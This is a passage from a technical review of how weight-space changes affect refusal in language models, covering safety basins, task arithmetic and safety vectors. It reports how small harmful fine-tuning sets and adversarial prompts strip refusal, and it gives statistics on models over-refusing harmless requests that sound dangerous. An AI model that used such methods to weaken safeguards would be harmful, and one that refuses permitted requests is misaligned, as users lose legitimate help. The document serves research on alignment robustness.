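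*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana et al., 2023) argues that if a barrier prevents two image classifiers from being linearly connected, they rely on different mechanisms, such as an object's shape in one and an incidental cue in the other. This does not imply that linearly connected models share the same mechanisms, so a low-loss line between an aligned model and its fine-tuned version does not establish that the fine-tuned model has kept whatever made the original refuse.

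### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured refusal along lines in weight space. Their main experiments covered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They divided each line into 20 steps, gave the model at each point the first 80 AdvBench requests, and counted refusals by keyword matching.

One experiment interpolated between the weights of the base model Llama-2-7B and those of its chat version. As expected, harmful compliance was much lower at the chat end, but models close to the chat model were just as safe as the chat model. This surprised the researchers, because the ease of breaking refusal by fine-tuning had suggested that small changes to an aligned model's weights would make it much less safe.

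They then moved each chat model in random directions. Layers differ in size, so they rescaled the random direction d separately in each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖.

A move of α = 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their norm. Within α = ±0.5, all four models kept refusing near the starting point, then stopped almost all at once as α moved further from zero. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models kept refusing a "safety basin". It was wider for Llama-2-13B-Chat than for the 7B version.

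Part of the measured loss of safety occurs because the model stops producing coherent text. At α = ±0.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced meaningless fragments, which keyword matching counts as harmful compliance. But at α = −0.25 it solved an arithmetic problem in fluent prose and began a guide to creating computer viruses, though the guide had little content. At α = +0.25 it refused the same request. So along this line, at least in the negative direction, the model stopped refusing before it lost fluency. Scoring the answers with LLaMAGuard 2, a model that classifies them as safe or unsafe, gave a similar basin shape.

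Random weight changes could also restore refusals. Peng and colleagues tried six adversarial prompts written to break Llama-2-7B-Chat. Four worked on the original weights, but the prompts were much less effective on some slightly altered versions of the model. An attacker who tunes a prompt to one set of weights probably stops soon after the model starts to comply, which leaves the refusal margin just below zero. A small weight change can then restore the refusal, but it does not affect refusals of plain harmful requests, which have large margins. Both findings fit the S-shaped relation between margins and refusal rates.

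Peng and colleagues contrast the sharp edge of the basin with a gradual decline in capability, and conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety. Their evidence comes from moving the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat along one random direction and testing the model on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In two of the subjects, the model got its best or joint-best score at some distance from the original weights.

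Later work by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, contradicts that conclusion. They marked generated answers as right or wrong and found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding too. As they added more random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its coding score fell from 0.88 with no noise to 0.86 at a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight, 0.74 at 0.004 and 0.11 at 0.0055. They attribute the gradual decline in the earlier work to scoring by likelihood, which changes smoothly even while the answers stay the same. The contrast between safety and capability may therefore come mostly from how each was scored.

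Chen and colleagues do not think thresholds fully explain the basin, because noise changed the wording of Qwen's refusals but Qwen still refused. However, all the refusals they print begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The wording varied only after this opening, when the response was already a refusal, as one would expect if noise shrank the refusal margin without bringing it to zero.

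### What the basin predicted about fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues measured the basin with a score called VISAGE. It is the average of 100 minus the harmful compliance rate, over random moves with α between −0.5 and 0.5, using only points where compliance is below 100%. They averaged the score over three random directions. It mainly reflects the basin's depth, because excluding points beyond the edge lets a narrow basin score as high as a wide one.

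The idea was that models with higher scores would stay safer after fine-tuning. The four models ranked Llama-3, Llama-2, Mistral, Vicuna, but the researchers fine-tuned only Llama-2 and Vicuna. These are the harmful compliance rates on all 520 AdvBench requests:

| Harmful training examples | Llama-2 (score 85.3) | Vicuna (score 73.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
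| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The ranking is right every time, but this is weak evidence. A random guess would order two models correctly half the time, and the compliance rates before fine-tuning give the same order. Comparing Llama-3 with Llama-2 would have been a better test, because Llama-3 has the better score but Llama-2 has a slightly better starting rate, by one request in 520. The score is also somewhat unstable. The paper gives Vicuna's as 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another, and removing the system prompt from an older Mistral model cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8 without changing the weights.

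VISAGE cannot rank different updates to the same model, because it doesn't use the update or the training data. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, Llama-2 ended at 0.2% harmful compliance and Vicuna at 1.3%. Each model's VISAGE score before fine-tuning was the same with or without the safe examples.

They say the difference arises because harmful fine-tuning moves the model out of its basin, while the mixed data keeps it inside. Their plots of the model after each of five passes through the harmful data do show it moving steadily outwards. But the basin is defined as the region where the model still refuses, so saying that the model left it describes the loss of refusal more than it explains it.

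### Distance is a poor guide without direction

The random moves in these experiments were far larger than typical fine-tuning updates. With 20 steps between α = −0.5 and 0.5, each step changed a layer by about 5% of the norm of its weights. Kowsher and Chen's fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on BoolQ changed every group of weight matrices by less than 1.1%, so the whole update was smaller than one step.

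Chen and colleagues make the comparison within one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With random noise of standard deviation 0.003 on every weight, it still responded safely at least 90% of the time. Noise of that size has a total length of about 251, which they use as the radius of the basin:

| Move from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.003 | 251 |
| To Qwen's official long-context version | 152 |
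| To the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |

They take the short distances as support for their claim that benign fine-tuning inside the basin preserves a model's abilities. The table is better evidence that the basin's radius is a poor guide to refusal. It doesn't report refusal rates, but the base model lies only a tenth of the way to the basin's edge, and it complied with 33.5% of harmful requests in Wang, Shi and colleagues' tests.

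The reason is that almost none of the random noise's length lies along the few directions that matter for safety. Here the noise moves the model by about 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. The AdvBench update would move it 24 times as far if it pointed entirely along a direction that controls refusal, and the longer Alpaca update could move it 1,000 times as far. A model can therefore keep refusing after a large random change to its weights, yet stop refusing after a much smaller change along a direction that controls refusal.

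Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that holds in every direction, for a model that gets fresh random noise of standard deviation σ on its weights. If the noisy model is safe a fraction p of the time before an update, then afterwards it is safe at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls to one half for an update of length 0.004. Even the AdvBench update is 18 times longer than that, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

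### Refusal along fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues also replaced the random direction with the directions of three real updates to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Safety held up about as well towards the official long-context version as it did in random directions. The basin was narrower and its edge steeper along the direction of one pass through Alpaca. The third update was ten training steps on AdvBench, which taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Safety collapsed quickly along that direction, while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

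A similar contrast appeared between gradients from two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and the other with hidden security flaws. Safety failed much sooner along the insecure-code direction, while MMLU scores held up about equally well along both. These results support ranking update directions by how quickly refusal fails along them.

These curves are less informative about scaling, because the researchers stretched every update to the length of the random moves. On the grid they used for random noise, one step is about 42 units long, while the longer Alpaca update is 3.1. If they used a similar grid for the fine-tuning directions, the whole line from the aligned model to the Alpaca model fits inside the first step, and the rest of the curve covers models far beyond the Alpaca model. So we can't tell from these curves whether half of the actual Alpaca update does half the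 damage. Testing this would take a much finer grid, preferably with refusal margins as well as rates.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of a weight change on safety depends on its direction. Llama-2-7B stayed safe under much larger moves along the alignment direction (the aligned weights minus the unaligned weights) than along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples. This tolerance has a limit, because moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction leads to the unaligned model.

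Random changes to a model's weights are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that moves at right angles to this direction are the dangerous ones is therefore too broad. They report an average cosine similarity to the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, and treat the smaller number as a sign of special structure. But even within a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. The harmful updates are therefore no closer to a right angle than chance would make them, and the random baseline looks oddly high.

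### A case where behaviour changed smoothly

In Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, the lines connect models that learned different preferences. The researchers took LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on Alpaca, and trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each on a different reward model (a model that scores answers). For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two updates from the shared starting weights θ₀, the models on the line between the copies are

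θ(s) = θ₀ + (1 − s)Δ₁ + sΔ₂.

Interpolation is also a simple way to merge task updates, so evaluating models along the line shows how two updates behave together as well as how each one scales.

Moving along the line traded one reward for the other without any collapse in between. The rewards were at least as high as linear interpolation between the endpoints' rewards would give, which meets Rame and colleagues' definition of linear mode connectivity for rewards. The trade-offs were about as good as those from training new models on weighted mixtures of the two rewards, and took much less computation. On news summaries, interpolation scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340 on one measure of the gap to an ideal result, where lower is better. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

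Scores that changed smoothly did not always change linearly. In image captioning, one score of word overlap with human captions changed linearly with s and another changed quadratically. In an image generator, mixing in 10% or 20% of a second model raised the score on the first model's reward above what the first model achieved alone. The second model did poorly on that reward, so a straight line between the endpoints would have wrongly predicted a fall.

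Rame and colleagues suggest that interpolation works because, when two models' weights are close, averaging the weights is similar to averaging their predictions. They prove near-optimal results only for rewards that are quadratic in the weights. Unlike a refusal rate, the reward models in the LLaMA experiments grade each answer on a continuous scale, and none measured whether a model refuses harmful requests.

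## Adding and subtracting task updates

Rame and colleagues' interpolated models always combined two updates in shares that summed to one. Task arithmetic drops that restriction, so it can apply several updates at full strength or apply one in reverse. Researchers usually add an update to give a model a skill, or subtract one to remove a behaviour, without further training.

### Task vectors and the scaling coefficient

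Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. They fine-tune a model on one task and call the resulting weight update a task vector, τ. The edited weights are then

θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …) for addition, and θ₀ − λτ for subtraction,

where λ is a scaling coefficient. With a single vector and λ = 1, addition just gives back the fine-tuned model. Subtraction moves the weights to the opposite side of θ₀, where no training run has been. It therefore leans harder on linear reasoning: if moving along τ strengthens a behaviour, moving the other way should weaken it.

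Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trial and error on held-out data. They tried values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05 for image models and 0.1 for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For subtraction from image models, they took the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on a control task. For GPT-2, they took the largest λ that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 0.5. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

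### What subtraction removed

The image experiments used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. Ilharco and colleagues made task vectors for eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. On the largest CLIP model they tested, ViT-L/14, subtracting a task's vector reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%, so the direction of the task vector matters. The loss on ImageNet was bound to be small, because the rule for choosing λ excluded any value that reduced ImageNet accuracy much further.

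For GPT-2, they made a toxicity vector by fine-tuning on online comments with high toxicity ratings. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, starting with "I don't care if this is controversial", and counted how many a classifier labelled toxic. The last two columns below convert their rates into changes in log-odds:

| GPT-2 model | Original | Vector added (λ = 1) | Vector subtracted | Log-odds, added | Log-odds, subtracted |
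|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.8% | 57% | 0.8% | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| Medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 1.8% | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 2.5% | +3.8 | −0.4 |

For GPT-2 Large, subtraction worked better than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which left 1.8% of texts toxic. Subtraction raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9, exactly the limit. For GPT-2 Small, the effect of subtraction is hard to distinguish from chance, since using a random vector left 3.2% of texts toxic, which differs from the subtraction result by seven texts in a thousand.

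Linear reasoning predicts the correct direction of change in all three models. It can't predict the rates, because adding the vector to GPT-2 Large raised toxicity by 52 points, while subtracting it could lower toxicity by less than five. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no lower limit. If they changed in proportion to λ, the falls in toxicity would imply coefficients of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three models. But GPT-2 Small's perplexity rose by only 0.1, so the selection rule would probably have allowed a coefficient larger than the implied 0.1. At least for that model, subtraction seems to have reduced toxicity less than the effect of addition would predict.

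A toxicity vector also contains whatever else the model learned from the comments. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits each vector into a part in directions shared with other task vectors and a part unique to the task. Subtracting only the unique part of a toxicity vector reduced toxicity by 47% on ToxiGen, a test set for hateful text, and preserved performance on general-knowledge tests. Subtracting the whole vector harmed that performance. The parts of this additive decomposition do have different effects, but the split depends on which other vectors the researchers include, so it isn't a fixed property of the toxicity update.

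### What addition kept

Ilharco and colleagues scored merged models by normalised accuracy, which divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Adding pairs of image vectors gave 98.9% on average. With all eight vectors, the best merged model reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight tasks together. The method also worked on T5, a text model from Google. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six fine-tuned versions published by others, for tasks such as summarising news and classifying film reviews. Adding pairs of vectors from these versions gave 96.7% on average.

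A λ between 0.3 and 0.5 was often close to the best, but the best value varied a lot between experiments. These results show that a good merged model often exists somewhere along the summed direction, but not that one could have predicted where.

The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, except for those from related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that this is why the vectors interfere so little. It can't be the full explanation, because two updates at right angles can still interact when both have a component along a direction of high curvature.

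### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out what a model would have to do for task arithmetic to work perfectly. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. For a chosen range of coefficients αₜ, the model should satisfy

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ,

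f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets.

This property is called weight disentanglement. On a picture of a car, the merged model should give the same output as the model with only the car vector, even though it also contains the traffic-sign vector. On a picture that belongs to none of the tasks, it should behave like the original model.

A disentangled model satisfies superposition for these vectors, because at most one of them affects any given input. It need not satisfy scaling, since the output on car pictures can be any function of the car coefficient, linear or not. Disentanglement also avoids the problem with thresholds and rates, because adding the other vectors doesn't change the outputs on a task's inputs, so it doesn't change the loss or error rate on them either.

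Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from the ideal with the disentanglement error. For two tasks, this is the share of each task's inputs on which the merged model predicts a different label from the model with only that task's vector, summed over both tasks. For the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the error was low near the original weights and rose when the coefficients exceeded 1. A T5 model with one vector from film reviews and another from question answering also had a region of low error. Because the error includes only changed labels, it can stay low even when the logits change a lot.

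### The linear regime does not explain it

Before this work, the leading explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime. Ilharco and colleagues had some evidence consistent with this. Merged models did best when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate. Adding two vectors with λ = 0.5 also gave about the same accuracy as averaging the outputs of the two fine-tuned models, and these two procedures are identical in the linear regime.

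Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They took the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and put them into the first-order expansion around the original weights, as Malladi and colleagues had done with RoBERTa. If the linear part of the model's response explained task arithmetic, the resulting linearised model should do as well as the real one. They also tried fine-tuning the linearised model from the start, so that the vectors suited it. For addition, the table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks after adding all eight vectors. For subtraction, it gives the average accuracy that remained on the task they were trying to remove, with about 95% of ImageNet accuracy preserved:

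| | Add: B/32 | Add: B/16 | Add: L/14 | Subtract: B/32 | Subtract: B/16 | Subtract: L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Same vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning the linearised model | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

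With the same vectors, the linearised ViT-B/32 recovered 38% of the improvement that the real model got from addition, and the linearised ViT-L/14 recovered 52%. A first-order prediction would therefore get the direction of the improvement right but greatly underestimate its size. The rest of the improvement evidently came from the nonlinear part of the response.

But the linearised model did better at subtraction, and its normalised accuracy for addition was also higher, at 81.9% against 76.5% on ViT-B/32. It was much less accurate on each single task but lost a smaller share of that accuracy in the merge. Fine-tuning the linearised model from the start removed most of the gap in single-task accuracy, which is why the last row of the table is the best in almost every column.

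A linearised model takes two to three times as long to run because it has to compute the gradient term for every input. Linearised fine-tuning also does not always make up the lost accuracy. For an image classifier pretrained only on ImageNet labels, it raised normalised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.1% but lowered actual accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%.

### Linearity is not enough either

In a linearised model the effects of task vectors on the outputs add exactly, but nothing stops one task's vector from changing the outputs on another task's inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, state the missing condition:

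τₜ·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x that belongs to another task.

If a model has two weights and its output has gradient (1, 0) on inputs from task A and (0.6, 0.8) on inputs from task B, an update of (1, 0) raises the output by 1 on A and by 0.6 on B. An update of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change the output on B, but it raises the output on A by only 0.8.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already found that linearity didn't help when they fine-tuned linearised image models from random weights instead of pretrained ones. On ViT-B/32, single-task accuracy reached 27.8%, but adding the eight task vectors gave 3.8%, slightly worse than the untrained network's 5.3%, even though the outputs added exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning from random weights failed in the same way, so whatever prevents tasks from interfering with each other must come from pretraining.

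Even after pretraining, linearised vectors interfere with each other. *TAK*, a method from *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026), adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning for changing the hidden representations of other tasks' inputs. In a linearised model, the squared size of that change is exactly quadratic in the update, much like the Fisher approximation to the change in a model's answers. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) compared linearised fine-tuning with and without the penalty on ViT-B/32. With the penalty, accuracy after adding eight vectors was 86.1% rather than 78.9%, and accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector was 2.8% rather than 9.3%. Both versions are linear, so the improvement must come from less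 interference between tasks.

Iurada and colleagues take a cheaper route that needs no data from other tasks. They train only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive and freeze all the others, which make up 90% to 99% of the model. This could work because the least sensitive weights turn out to be similar across tasks: removing those that one task's data identified barely affected accuracy on the others. Here are their results for ViT-B/32 and for T5-Large, the largest text model they tested:

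| Training method | Add: ViT-B/32 | Add: T5-Large | Subtract: ViT-B/32 | Subtract: T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 47.7% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.3% | 75.4% | 24.0% | 41.5% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.7% | 69.4% | 11.2% | 41.4% |
| Least sensitive weights only | 79.7% | 79.1% | 11.0% | 37.2% |

The language results matter more for refusal, and they are much less favourable to linearisation. On T5-Large, linearisation made addition worse and hardly changed subtraction, where even the best method left most of the target accuracy in place. Iurada and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on one language task already had little effect on the others, which would leave linearisation with little to improve. The benefits of linearity found in CLIP may therefore not carry over to language models.

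### Making ordinary models easier to combine

Later methods try to get the benefits of linearised fine-tuning without running a linearised model. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input. This brought the linearised model's single-task accuracy closer to the real model's. Adding eight vectors on ViT-B/32 gave 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On seven language tasks with Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, their scores average 85.3% for attention-only fine-tuning, 77.8% for linearised fine-tuning and 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

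Their explanation is that attention layers behave more linearly than the network as a whole. Their ablation casts doubt on whether the gain comes from attention specifically. Training the attention and feed-forward layers together, including biases, updated most of the network and still gave 77.8% on ViT-B/32, which preserved nearly all of the gain.

Sommariva and colleagues instead train an ordinary model to imitate a linearised one. The two learn the same task side by side, and a penalty pulls the ordinary model's last hidden activations towards those of the linearised model. At each step, the researchers scale both updates by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing activations, so the ordinary model has to match the linearised one at partial updates as well as the full one. A second penalty discourages both models from changing their activations on a broad reference dataset,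 which stands in for any task someone might add later.

They report accuracy both for the best λ and for λ = 1, which means simply adding the vectors at full strength. The image columns are for eight tasks on ViT-B/32, and the language columns for six tasks on T5-Base about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Training method | Images, λ = 1 | Images, best λ | Language, λ = 1 | Language, best λ |
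|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.4% | 48.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 78.2% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Attention layers only | 22.5% | 78.2% | 51.6% | 76.7% |
| Least sensitive weights only | 53.3% | 77.9% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Imitating a linearised model | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, adding the vectors at full strength (λ = 1) produced a model worse than the one before any fine-tuning, so the success of ordinary task arithmetic depends heavily on the choice of λ. The quadratic account from the discussion of curvature suggests why a small λ helps. Reducing λ to 0.3 reduces each vector's first-order effect to 30%, but the interaction between any two vectors falls to 9%, and eight vectors have 28 such interactions. Classification can tolerate the weaker first-order effect because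 a prediction is correct as long as the right label has the highest score.

Removing each penalty in turn showed that the imitation penalty did most to make the model respond linearly to weight changes, while the reference-data penalty did most to confine each vector's effect to its own task. The reference-data penalty alone came closer to the full method's accuracy than the imitation penalty alone. This agrees with Iurada and colleagues' claim that localisation matters more than linearity. The full method takes three times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, and it was no better than linearised fine-tuning at subtraction on ViT-B/32 (9.6% of target accuracy remained, compared with 9.3%).

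Sommariva and colleagues ran a small test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the closest any of this work comes to a modern chat model. They trained one copy to be more helpful and another to be more concise, then added the first update at full strength and the second at strengths from 0 to 5. Imitation gave about the same trade-offs between helpfulness and conciseness as linearised training, as measured by reward-model scores. They used no reference penalty in this test and did not measure refusals.

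### Harmful requests can concern any task's subject

Weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, which is reasonable for cars and handwritten digits but not for refusal. The claim about refusal is an inference from the definition, and none of these papers tested it.

Suppose one update comes from training on chemistry questions and another from training to refuse dangerous requests. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent falls within both tasks. The formula would then require the merged model to respond exactly as both the chemistry model and the refusal-trained model do, which is possible only if those two models already give the same response. The same problem arises with requests for malware if the first update comes from a coding task, or requests for threats if it comes from a writing task.

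One could instead define the chemistry task narrowly, as the harmless questions in its training data. Harmful requests would then fall outside the task, and a disentangled update would not change any refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with Llama, refusals stayed roughly the same after training on GSM8K but changed a lot after training on Alpaca. Disentanglement from refusal therefore has to be measured separately for each update. The usual disentanglement error can't measure it, because it averages over inputs from the two tasks and leaves out requests that belong to neither.

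*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the first-order approximation holds, two tasks are disentangled when the model's outputs on them depend on separate sets of internal features. The paper adds that real models rarely meet this condition and that the guarantee fails when tasks share features. A model presumably needs some of the same chemistry knowledge to answer a question about solvents and to recognise a request for a nerve agent, so some sharing seems unavoidable.

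Even to first order, an update can lower, raise or leave unchanged the refusal margin on a harmful request, whether or not the request resembles the training data. Shared features therefore don't guarantee that an update will weaken refusal.

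## Adding, subtracting and merging updates that carry safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Task arithmetic suggests a repair that takes little compute, which is to create a weight update that carries safety behaviour and add it to the model's weights. Researchers call such an update a safety vector.

### Building a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, start from an additive decomposition. They assume that fine-tuning an aligned model produces the update

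Δθ = Δ_task − λΔ_safe,

where Δ_safe is the safety vector and λ is a positive number for how much safety the fine-tuning removed. Adding γΔ_safe leaves Δ_task − (λ − γ)Δ_safe, so setting γ equal to λ would undo the damage and keep the new skill.

Computing Δ_safe as the aligned model's weights minus the base model's usually mixes helpfulness with refusal, because alignment training usually teaches both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. Their safety vector is therefore a harmful update with its sign reversed, and adding it relies on the same assumption as subtracting a toxicity vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting unwanted behaviour is limited in practice by the need to first train a model that isolates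 it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on five datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and each time added the matching safety vector at half strength (γ = 0.5). GPT-4 then judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of them. The changes in log-odds below are a conversion of the published rates:

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA: before → after | Log-odds | Full: before → after | Log-odds |
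|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca in Chinese | 36.0% → 15.0% | −1.2 | 28.9% → 7.1% | −1.7 |
| Alpaca in Hindi | 21.2% → 6.2% | −1.4 | 8.0% → 1.3% | −1.9 |
| Alpaca in English | 33.2% → 13.5% | −1.2 | 34.0% → 9.4% | −1.6 |
| Code | 46.4% → 20.9% | −1.2 | 27.0% → 3.9% | −2.2 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 31.1% → 10.5% | −1.4 | 12.9% → 1.8% | −2.1 |

The predicted direction of change was right all ten times. If effects add, the same vector should also have the same effect whichever fine-tuned model it is added to. With LoRA, the fall in the rate of harmful answers ranges from 15 to 25 percentage points, but it is nearly constant in log-odds. This is some of the best evidence that linear reasoning can predict the size of a safety change. The effect was less consistent on 200 requests from another test set, where the falls in log-odds for the same LoRA models ranged from 1.1 to 2.4. Some of that spread is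 noise, because the lowest rates come from only a few harmful answers.

The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, so the other test sets are needed to check whether the effect generalises. On 196 questions about different topics, average harmful compliance for the LoRA models fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. The vector worked less well across languages. For the models fine-tuned on Chinese and English Alpaca, it lowered harmful compliance on Chinese translations of the questions from 55.1% to 37.8%, a drop of about 0.7 in log-odds, compared with 1.2 on the English originals.

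Task scores for the LoRA models fell by only 0.8 points on average. The largest drop, from 15.9% to 14.6% on a coding test, was two problems out of 164. When the strength γ was varied on one of the Chinese models, task performance stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, where safety reached that of the original chat model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also set a random 30% of the fine-tuning update's entries to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. To first order, this should change little, because the effects of millions of small random changes mostly cancel. The effect was usually small, but for the Hindi LoRA model it cut harmful compliance from 21.2% to 9.0% without a safety vector.

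These results don't confirm that fine-tuning had moved the weights backwards along the safety vector, because any update that strengthens refusal could make up for lost refusals, whatever caused the loss. Measuring how much each fine-tuning update overlaps with the vector would test the decomposition more directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested harmful questions and ordinary tasks, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they would not have detected whether the vector made the model refuse those too.

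### Harmless requests that sound harmful

There is a first-order reason to expect this side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the neural tangent kernel between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and found that it stayed especially large throughout safety training. A step that teaches a model to refuse the harmful requests therefore strongly affects the look-alikes too. After safety training in these experiments, two models resisted over 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes.

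Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to avoid the spillover by changing only some of the weights. They estimated which output channels of the feed-forward layers do most to separate refusals from compliant answers, and selected the top 15% or 20%, which make up less than 5% of the model. They then trained only those channels in two copies of the model, using the same harmful requests but teaching one copy to start with a refusal and the other to start by complying. They multiplied the difference between the copies' weights by a strength α and added the result to the original model.

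For comparison, they computed the same kind of difference with LoRA on every linear layer and scaled it until the model refused about as many harmful requests. They report that the model with this whole-model update "almost always" refused significantly more harmless requests. That would support the view that when two updates produce equal refusal of harmful requests, the more localised one causes fewer refusals of harmless ones.

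Their detailed results for Gemma-3-4B make the ranking less certain. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model refused, then the share of harmless ones:

| Category | Whole model, α = 1.0 | Whole model, α = 1.5 | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6% / 2.2% | 96.0% / 7.8% | 90.8% / 2.8% |
| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 92.4% / 1.4% | 91.0% / 1.2% |
| Health advice | 47.2% / 4.2% | 89.0% / 40.2% | 52.2% / 9.6% |
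| Legal advice | 23.8% / 3.2% | 81.8% / 34.4% | 36.8% / 11.2% |
| Sexual content | 83.0% / 3.6% | 99.0% / 32.2% | 74.2% / 3.2% |

A fair comparison of selectivity needs strengths at which both methods make the model refuse equally many harmful requests. At α = 1.5 the whole-model update looks much less selective than the restricted one, but it also makes the model refuse far more harmful requests in some categories. Interpolating the log-odds between the tested strengths gives an estimate of where harmful refusals are equal. At that point, the model refuses about half as many harmless requests in the health and legal advice categories with the whole-model update as with the restricted one, and the two are within about a percentage point of each other in the other categories.

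In a better-controlled comparison, Kasliwal and colleagues trained the feed-forward output matrices with and without channel selection. For crime on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selection cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6% and refusals of harmful ones from 86.0% to 83.6%. For sexual content, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.8% to 7.2% and barely changed refusals of harmful ones. Which method is more selective seems to depend on the model and the category, though they used only one random seed per setting.

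Their strength sweep is useful for judging scaling. These are the whole-model results for health advice on Gemma-3-4B, with log-odds converted from the rates:

| α | Harmful refused | Log-odds | Harmless refused | Log-odds |
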